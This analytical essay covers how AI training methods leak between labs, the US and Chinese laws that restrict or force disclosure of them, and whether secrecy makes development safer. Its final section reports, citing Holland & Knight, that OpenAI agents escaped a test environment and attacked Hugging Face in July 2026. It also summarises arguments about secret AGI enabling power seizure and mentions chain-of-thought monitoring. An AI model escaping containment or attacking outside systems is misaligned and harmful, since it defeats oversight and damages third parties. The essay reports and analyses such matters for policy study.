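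In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the watchdog that works for Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although people often describe it as rescinded in May 2025. For 18 months, exporters of the most advanced closed weights had a legal duty that officials had orders not to enforce.

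BIS worked on a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule's chip controls, but a draft disappeared from the government's review system in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for weights, and does not replace that entry with another control on weights.

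What it restricts is computing power. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, because BIS used to hold that renting out computing capacity was a service and exported nothing. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so the limit is

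12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 of these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is about eight times the computation used to train GPT-3, but a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses today. If officials can enforce the limit, a follower that has learned a leading lab's methods will find it harder to rent enough chips to apply those methods at full scale.

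The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the authority to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS (2026) said the rule restricting remote access was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

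### Sanctions and the bills on distillation

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the US government can sanction foreign companies and individuals for trade secret theft without proving its case in court. Officials need only find that the target knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, and that the theft has contributed, or is likely to contribute, to a serious threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy.

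The October 2026 sanctions on Ding's company seem to be based on this law. The State Department used the law's wording, and the cut-off date it gave for the theft, 5 January 2023, is the day the law was enacted. A penalized company still keeps whatever it has learned.

Members of Congress want similar measures against distillation. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the bill would order an assessment of attacks on closed American models and a public list of the attackers. It would also authorise the government to sanction attackers and add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A draft directed the government to look for offenders in China and Russia,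 according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A day later, the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

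The government can already do much of what the bill authorises. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has specific reasons to think the company acts against American security or foreign policy. By mid-October, it had not listed any company for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The bill would mainly add a duty to investigate and publish names. The Center for Data Innovation supports the aim but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

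Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, used Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. The bill would not affect this, since it protects only closed American models and Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. But China's government can easily point to this example when Washington calls the technique theft.

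Two other proposals would help labs defend themselves but wouldn't make distillation a crime. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House and Senate, would let developers share information about attacks and coordinate their responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). This would meet one of Helen Toner's requests. A bill from October would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

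### Secrecy orders and classified research

The US government can sometimes make a private inventor keep an idea secret, even if no public money funded it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must issue a secrecy order on a patent application if a defence agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. Disclosing the invention is then punishable by up to two years in prison. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may claim compensation. Around 6,000 orders are in force.

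Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, so they hardly affect frontier labs' methods. A patent would make the method public, and a lab that prefers a trade secret never applies for one. A case from cryptography shows what can happen when officials use these orders on researchers who want to publish. In 1978 the National Security Agency had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

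Under the executive order that normally governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. They could classify work that a lab does under a defence contract, but not a training method that the lab developed with its own money for its own products.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has treated nearly all information about their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, until the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress would have to pass a new law to do the same for AI, and defining what that law covered would be much harder. Few companies have a civilian use for the design of a hydrogen bomb, but the same method may make an AI model better at planning both attacks and delivery routes.

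Such a law would also face free-speech objections under the First Amendment. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. The government obtained one in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

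US appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not settle which restrictions the government may justify. A court might accept a narrow ban on publishing one demonstrably dangerous method, but it would be much more likely to strike down a general duty to get permission before publishing AI research.

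These objections concern public speech. They help a researcher far less against a confidentiality agreement, because the researcher consented to it and courts routinely enforce such agreements.

### China's limits on travel and technology

China can more directly restrict the people who hold know-how. Its exit and entry law allows officials to stop citizens from going abroad if their departure might endanger national security or interests. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that America might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding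 their passports.

The reports describe instructions and pressure, not a published rule, so outsiders can't tell how many people they affect. Someone who stays at home can still write papers, answer emails and give a talk by video. A travel limit mainly prevents researchers from taking jobs abroad and from having the long personal contact through which tacit knowledge passes. Researchers who can't visit foreign laboratories or conferences also learn less from them, and Chinese scientists working in America may hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again.

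China also has export controls on know-how, and they explicitly name particular kinds of AI. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer TikTok's recommendation algorithm to a buyer. The United States has no equivalent control on the methods behind language models, and Chinese developers have published many of their methods.

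### Laws that require disclosure

Meanwhile, governments are making developers reveal more. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document the architecture, number of weights, training methods, data and compute. Most of this goes to the EU's AI Office on request, not to the public, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content and give companies that build on their models enough information to use them properly. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

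A follower can't learn much from the public summary, which names large data sources and broad categories but not how the data was mixed or cleaned. The confidential file would be far more useful. If the AI Office collects such files from several labs, it will join data vendors and evaluators as outsiders who know about several labs' work, and it will need security strong enough to protect that information.

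California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. They may black out trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

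Risk reports of this kind contain little that would help anyone train a model. A separate California law, AB 2013, comes closer to making developers share know-how. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. The dispute is about how much detail developers must give. A list of every dataset with its share of the mixture might save a follower months of experiments, but a general statement such as "We used licensed books and public websites" would not help.

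### Which tools reach which channels

| Tool | Channels it reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Theft, and breaches of confidence by staff, suppliers, data vendors and evaluators | General skill, independent discovery, published methods |
| Copyright | Leaked or stolen code | The method behind the code |
| Non-competes | Job changes, for a limited time | Void in California |
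| Competition law | None: it keeps job changes open | Allows limited terms for joint projects |
| Export control of technology | Conversation, job changes and work with suppliers, if the technology is on the list | Published research; no apparent entry for language-model training methods |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | None directly: it limits the compute for using know-how | Smaller amounts of rented compute |
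| Sanctions | Theft, and possibly distillation | Come after the know-how has left |
| Distillation bills | Distillation | Not yet law |
| Secrecy orders | Patent applications | Methods that labs never try to patent |
| Classification | Papers, talks and job changes in government work | Research that labs pay for themselves |
| Chinese travel limits | Visits, private conversation and jobs abroad | Papers and online contact |
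| Disclosure laws | None: they open a limited channel to regulators and the public | Exemptions for trade secrets |

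## Which channels matter most?

People who study AI labs disagree about which channels matter most because they disagree about how much an unpublished method is worth. Some think secret methods are now a decisive advantage and theft is the main way to lose it. Others think the labs have few valuable secrets left. Still others think compute matters more than secrecy because it determines who can use a method at all.

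### Secret methods as a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that secrets are important. He estimated that better methods make the same compute about three times as effective each year. A lab that kept its methods secret for two years would therefore gain as much as from having ten times as many chips, and after four years, a hundred times as many. He guessed that American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs only about threefold. He saw little sense in giving up chip sales to achieve that while letting equally valuable methods leak.

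He expected the gap between the leading labs and their followers to widen, even though open models were already good at the time. He argued that followers were still using recent methods because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but that the labs had now stopped. He thought the most valuable secrets would be ways past the "data wall", the point where developers run out of good text to train on. He expected these methods to come from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and thought a Chinese developer without them would be stuck however many chips it had.

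He also thought labs could keep such secrets. Thousands of people had access to the important ones, but probably only dozens at any lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation. The comparison is too favourable to AI labs, because trading firms don't sell a product that reveals their discoveries, and they often hold departing staff to long, paid non-competes, which California doesn't allow.

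Aschenbrenner's historical example is Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement suggesting that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish it. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and had nothing to check it against, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this mistake decisive. Some historians give it less weight, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon attributed Bothe's error to impurities in the graphite.

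He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He was right that reinforcement learning would be important, and Chinese developers did have reasoning models within that time. But DeepSeek had published the core of its training method before OpenAI released o1-preview, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets.

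### Few secrets left to protect

Buck Shlegeris takes nearly the opposite view, mainly because open models stay so close to the best closed ones. His post with Anders lists three past secrets about algorithms that would have been useful to know earlier: the Chinchilla finding, reinforcement learning on a chain of thought, and the negative result that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks was not enough to produce enormous gains. All three are now public, and Shlegeris suspects there are fewer such secrets today.

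He also knows of little that all the leading labs know and outsiders don't, which fits his low estimate of the value of inside access.

However, his list covers only secrets that matter for safety, and he can't include any that a lab has successfully kept. Distillation may also make open models look closer in methods than they are.

### Compute decides who can use a method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

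p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get better. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as methods get better. Together, these improvements can be very large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

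Training to a given level of performance gets cheaper each year, so more developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect). Developers can also get more performance from the same budget, and this helps the developer with the largest budget too (the performance effect).

One paper divides developers into three groups. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies adding AI to their products, spend significant sums but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals and academic researchers. When a new capability becomes possible, the groups with the largest budgets reach it first, and by the time an individual can afford it, the largest investors have moved well beyond it.

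Suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on training, and each dollar goes three times as far every year. The developer with $100 million reaches the richest one's present level after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

and the developer with $1 million needs about 6.3 years. These delays would exist even if every lab published every method immediately. They also don't shrink over time, because the richest developer benefits from the same improvements.

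Pilz and colleagues discuss several exceptions. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else can catch up. In markets where participants compete directly, such as trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Leaders can also increase their lead by raising their spending faster than others.

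Their basic model assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time, but they later drop this assumption. They note that frontier labs had become reluctant to publish, so new methods were spreading mainly through people who changed employers.

The disagreement can be put in numbers. If a leading lab has ten times a follower's compute, and its methods make each operation three times as productive, its total advantage is 30-fold. A follower that learned every method would still be behind by a factor of ten, so methods account for about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If the leader's methods were a hundred times as productive, Aschenbrenner's higher figure, they would account for two thirds. Shlegeris's view implies that methods raise productivity by much less.

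### What evidence would separate these views

The best test would compare a leading lab's model with a follower's model trained on the same amount of compute and without distillation. If the leading lab's model were much better, the difference would have to come from its private methods or data. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the leading labs no longer publish how much compute they use, and few followers can show that they trained their models without distillation.

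The available statistics partly support the view that compute matters most. In one comparison of language models, training compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Private techniques matter more for developers trying to reach a fixed level of performance cheaply. But leading labs may differ little in methods because they have all learned much the same things, and a follower without that knowledge could still be at a large disadvantage.

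In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported stronger defences against distillation, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. If Chinese labs now fall further behind, they were probably relying on distillation, rented chips or both. The two changes came so close together that it will be difficult to tell which one mattered.

The small gap between open and closed models doesn't by itself show which channels matter most, because Aschenbrenner can attribute it to leaks, Shlegeris to a lack of secrets, and others to distillation or good research by the followers. For small developers, the evidence already favours the view that compute is the main constraint, since they couldn't do a frontier training run even with a complete recipe. Among companies that can afford one, methods clearly matter, but nobody has measured how much.

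### Why closing one channel may gain little time

A simple model shows how several channels combine. Suppose each one has a constant chance per month of releasing a particular insight, independently of the others. The mean time until the insight escapes is then

T = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

where each λ is one channel's monthly rate. The following rates are invented:

| Channel | Monthly rate |
|---|---|
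| Papers | 0.10 |
| Job moves | 0.08 |
| Talk | 0.05 |
| Theft | 0.02 |
| Independent rediscovery | 0.05 |

The rates add up to 0.30 per month, so the insight escapes after 3.3 months on average. If the lab stops publishing, the mean rises only to 5 months, because the other channels remain open. If it closes everything except rediscovery, which it can't control, the mean is 20 months.

The benefit of closing one channel depends on which others are open. Preventing all theft extends the first mean by about a week, from 3.3 to 3.6 months. If the lab has already stopped papers, job moves and talk, preventing theft extends the mean from 14.3 to 20 months. Aschenbrenner's concern about theft therefore makes most sense for a lab that has already closed most of the easier routes.

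In practice the rates aren't constant. If a lab embargoes its papers for six months, the chance of a leak through them is zero during that time and high afterwards. Others are more likely to rediscover a technique once a product shows that it works.

The channels also affect one another. For example, researchers who can't publish may leave. If a ban on papers raised the rate for job moves from 0.08 to 0.12, the mean time would be 4.2 months instead of 5.

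The most important assumption is that any one channel is enough. Sometimes a follower needs both a published design and an experienced person to make it work. At the same rates for papers and job moves, getting both would take about 17 months on average. The lab could then stop the follower by closing either channel, unless the follower worked out the missing part itself. Needing both is probably common for large training runs, where judgment is important, and less common for a simple trick that anyone can test.

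Finally, the model treats an insight's escape as a single event. But an insight may reach a rival in San Francisco long before it reaches a university, and both may lack the means to use it.

### How fast methods leaked in other industries

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a 1985 paper by the economist Edwin Mansfield, uses information from 100 American companies. On average, competitors learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

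These figures are rough. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) put similar questions to companies in Flanders. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether information had leaked or someone had copied their work, but had trouble estimating how long it took. The analysis therefore relies mainly on whether leaks and copying had happened.

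Using an innovation also takes more than learning how it works. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products, in which imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal. Major new techniques in industries such as steel and brewing generally took more than ten years to reach all the large companies.

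Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives in 130 lines of business to rate channels for learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
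| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Companies' own research came first, which suggests that an innovator can lose much of its lead without leaking anything. Conversation came last, but it may still be important in AI. For new processes, a group of 43 industries rated hiring 5.1 and conversation 4.8 on average, higher than any other route. AI labs probably resemble these industries, because a training recipe is a process and researchers often change employers. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) also found that engineers often can't find specialised know-how in print and have a strong incentive to ask other specialists, including those at competing companies.

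The survey also casts doubt on the rate model's assumption that the channels are independent. Industries that rated hiring highly tended to rate conversation and publications highly too. These channels may therefore strengthen and weaken together, depending on how freely people in an industry mix.

Most executives surveyed thought only three to five companies could copy a major innovation. This is consistent with the compute view, since even in ordinary manufacturing few competitors had the means to use what they learned. The survey left out privately held companies, so it is a poor guide to start-ups.

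### Tracing AI techniques

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to systematically trace a set of named AI techniques from first use to wide use. The closest substitute is a comparison of model designs by machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, updated in April 2026. He notes that DeepSeek introduced its V3 design in December 2024 but that the design gained wide attention and adoption only after the company released R1 the following month.

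DeepSeek had already published one part of that design, the compressed working memory called multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in May 2024. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, released about 14 months later, in July 2025. DeepSeek's group-scoring method had also been public for 11 months before R1 made it famous. As with OpenAI's scaling laws, many developers apparently ignored a published method until they saw it work in a strong model.

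Small methods that need few resources can spread much faster than a new model design, which may have to wait for the next large training run. PowerCool, for example, spread quickly after an OpenAI model posted it online.

These examples all involve public methods. We can't trace a secret method the same way, because neither the lab that had it first nor the labs that learned it later will publish the date they got it.

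Independent discovery is particularly hard to recognise. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities found little sign of it around GPT-3. It has probably become more common since, as more well-funded teams work on the same problems. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, presented similar reasoning methods at the same time. In a report on allegations of copying, Fast Company Middle East wrote that Chinese companies can release models rivalling American ones within days or weeks. Companies can't build large models that quickly, so they must have started most of the work before the American release. They may still have used earlier leaks or distilled earlier models.

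### The channels compared

The table combines these findings with the cases from earlier sections. The speeds and difficulties are judgments, not measurements. The table also includes independent rediscovery for comparison, although in that case nothing leaves the lab.

| Channel | What it carries best | Speed | Who can use it | Strength of evidence | Difficulty of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
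| Papers and code | Designs, settings and proof that something works | Immediate after publication | Anyone, within their compute budget | Strong | Low for a lab, high for a government |
| Job moves | Judgment, recent results and failed experiments | Weeks to months | Labs with money and compute | Strong for moves, moderate for their effect | High in California |
| Talk and rumours | Short hints | Days to months | Experienced teams | Weak, mostly anecdotes | Very high |
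| Chip makers, cloud providers and investors | Hardware know-how and plans; methods in close partnerships | Months | Mainly the partners themselves | Strong for access, weak for passing it on | Moderate |
| Data vendors and evaluators | Tasks, scoring guides and weaknesses | Weeks to months | Labs that buy from the same vendor | Moderate for exposure, weak for use | Moderate |
| Distillation | Skills visible in answers | Weeks after release | Anyone with a model to train | Strong that it works, weak on its share of progress | High while the model is on sale |
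| Accidents | Weights, product code and plans | Hours | Often anyone | Strong | Moderate beforehand, nearly impossible afterwards |
| Theft | Documents and code | Unknown | Well-funded companies and states | Strong that it happens, very weak on results | Very high against states |
| Independent rediscovery | Ideas that several teams are close to | Months to years | Labs with good researchers and spare compute | Moderate | Impossible for the lab |

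### The order for different followers

For rival American labs, job moves probably matter most. These labs already have the compute and engineers to use a new method, and they have read the same papers. They mainly lack their competitors' unpublished results, which a new hire can explain and adapt. Talk comes second because experienced teams can use even a short hint. Papers come third because the leading American labs no longer publish their main recipes, though papers are still a source of useful ideas, especially those from China.

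Suppliers and data vendors come next. They see a lot of what labs do, but there is little evidence that they pass one lab's methods to another. Distillation is less useful at the frontier, because imitation alone seldom produces a better model than the original. Theft probably comes last, since an American lab can legally hire a competitor's researcher and would risk a great deal by stealing documents. Independent research may give these labs as much know-how as all the channels combined.

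For Chinese labs, papers and openly released models probably matter most. Chinese developers publish unusually detailed reports, so they can learn from one another as well as from abroad. Distillation comes second. Anthropic reported large volumes of it, and DeepSeek's experiment shows how much training on good answers can improve a smaller model. But Helen Toner may be right that distillation isn't the main reason these labs keep up.

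Job moves are the third most important channel. People who returned from abroad now run important research groups in China, and Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance tried to recruit nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. But far fewer people seem to move from American labs to China than between American labs. American data vendors rank fourth, because they can sell the skills they gained on frontier projects even if they keep each customer's files secret.

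For Chinese labs, theft is the hardest channel to rank. Based on public evidence, it ranks below these four, since Linwei Ding's company apparently built nothing close to a frontier model. But a successful operation by an intelligence service might leave no public evidence, and could make theft the most important channel. Chinese labs also need enough chips to use whatever they learn.

Small groups depend mostly on papers, code and models that others release. After the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5 model, others soon compressed it to run locally, according to Fast Company Middle East. Distillation comes second, because a few people can buy answers from a strong model and use them to adapt an open one. Accidental leaks come third. They are rare, but the LLaMA leak gave thousands of people a model they could not have trained.

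Job moves and theft matter little to small groups, which can seldom match a frontier lab's pay and cannot use a stolen recipe for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They benefit much more from cheap post-training and inference methods.

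## Would more secrecy make AI development safer?

Labs keep methods secret mainly to protect their business, but some people also think secrecy makes AI safer. They argue that a lab can take the time to be careful only if rivals can't quickly catch up, and that some methods are too dangerous to spread. Opponents argue that secrecy stops outsiders from finding faults and leaves decisions that affect everyone to a few people. The answer depends largely on what a lab hides, because hiding a training recipe has different effects from hiding what a model can do.

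### Why a careful lab might want a lead

A lab that stops work to test a model gives its rivals time to catch up. If it is eight months ahead and they advance at the usual speed, it can stop for eight months before they draw level. If they get its methods and advance twice as fast, it can stop for only four.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this problem into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses how much care to take, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of

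c − s

finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose the leader's skill is 0.6, and its only rival has a skill of 0.4 and takes no care at all. The leader can raise s to just under 0.2 and still win, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. If secrecy had kept the rival's skill down to 0.1, the leader could have raised s to almost 0.5, and the chance would have fallen to about 50%.

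In the same model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's skill, because a team that knows its lead is small takes only as much care as it can without losing that lead. This is an argument for hiding capabilities as well as methods. But the model leaves out regulators and outside researchers, who could use the same information to make the teams more careful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American labs to slow down without losing their lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs use the time to make models reliably do what people intend. He therefore also supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace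 AI development*.

Secrecy gives a lab this kind of time only if its nearest rival depends on leaks. A lab that hides its methods from China may still be only weeks ahead of an American competitor, which can do its own research and lawfully hire the lab's staff. The lab also has to use its lead to be more careful rather than to build something stronger. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This shows that a leading lab is willing to pause some training after a serious incident, but it doesn't show that a lab would pause for long or before an incident happens.

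The argument that secrecy can limit dangerous uses applies no matter who is ahead. Suppose a lab discovers a cheap way to make any openly released model much better at finding flaws in software. Once the method is public, criminals can apply it to a model they have already downloaded, and no company can cut off their access. Delaying publication by a few months would give software companies time to repair the flaws. This case for secrecy is much weaker for a general finding like Chinchilla, which helps with every use of a language model and gives attackers no special advantage.

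### What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes. It published a paper on the method but released only the smallest model, with 124 million weights. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks of each size before releasing a larger one.

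During that time, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, studied how easily the model's text fooled people and found diminishing returns from making the model larger.

Students had meanwhile copied GPT-2 on their own. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. Although OpenAI could persuade one student to wait, it had no way to stop others from publishing.

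OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no significant attempts, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest the company was worried about.

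OpenAI concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because it had described the method and released the smaller models, so determined people could build the rest. That conclusion was specific to GPT-2. When OpenAI withheld the weights of the far more expensive GPT-3, the public waited 23 months for a comparable model. With GPT-4, it also stopped describing the method.

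The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues also admit that they could not have seen what well-funded criminals or states were doing, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with the model. The episode is better evidence about withholding a model than about withholding a method, because OpenAI published the method from the start.

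### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a lab that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to develop stronger systems, because the lab's leaders will fear public anger, faster competition and being shut down.

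A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably get it wrong, since they would be in a hurry and would have incentives to believe they hadn't taken huge risks. Even if they got it right, a tiny group would control a system that could help them seize power. He expects the lab to tell the White House, which might then treat an employee who raised the alarm as a traitor. He compares this secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

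He used to think the opposite, that openness would cause a race won by whoever cut corners. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't. He also thinks he underestimated how much even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse such power.

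The history of GPT-3 partly supports his older view. Google had the means to build such a model but took the idea more seriously after OpenAI showed that it worked. Every large lab is now convinced that stronger models are worth building, so news of another advance may have less effect, though a rival could still learn from it which direction to try. American companies presumably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn more from an announcement than China would.

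Kokotajlo wants a lab to publish how well its internal models perform once they reach a certain level, explain publicly why it thinks they are safe, and let employees criticise that explanation. He does not want labs to publish their weights, because terrorists could use them, but he would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the lab is still using internally. He guesses that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for faults. This access would also create thousands of accounts that a distiller could try to steal or rent.

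Mozilla's Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness (2023), whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in defending open science. It argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous. Outsiders do find real faults, such as the leak of hidden reasoning that *Stolen Thoughts* exposed, but that research required only normal access to the models, not the training recipes. Most of Kokotajlo's demands also concern what a model can do and how its developer manages the risks, so a lab could meet them while keeping most of its methods secret.

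### Sharing safety work and holding back the rest

Many people in the industry would like labs to share what makes AI safer and keep secret what makes it more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once the inventors publish them, and that detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee the labs. He thinks a company should lead the field so that it can influence others, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

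Some safety findings are easy to separate from the know-how that makes models more capable. OpenAI's warning against training a model's chain of thought to look good helps any lab that wants to monitor its models, and a lab behind the frontier can't use it to build a stronger one.

Training from human feedback is much harder to classify. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published the method in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. By 2022 it had also become one of the best ways to make a language model useful. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race.

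If OpenAI had kept the technique secret, competitors would probably have had less useful products for a while, but also models that followed instructions less reliably and were harder to train to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, later defended the work, arguing that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder safety problems, and that developers had other ways to make models useful. His second point suggests that secrecy would not have delayed the race by much, but there is no way to test this, and Christiano was judging his own work.

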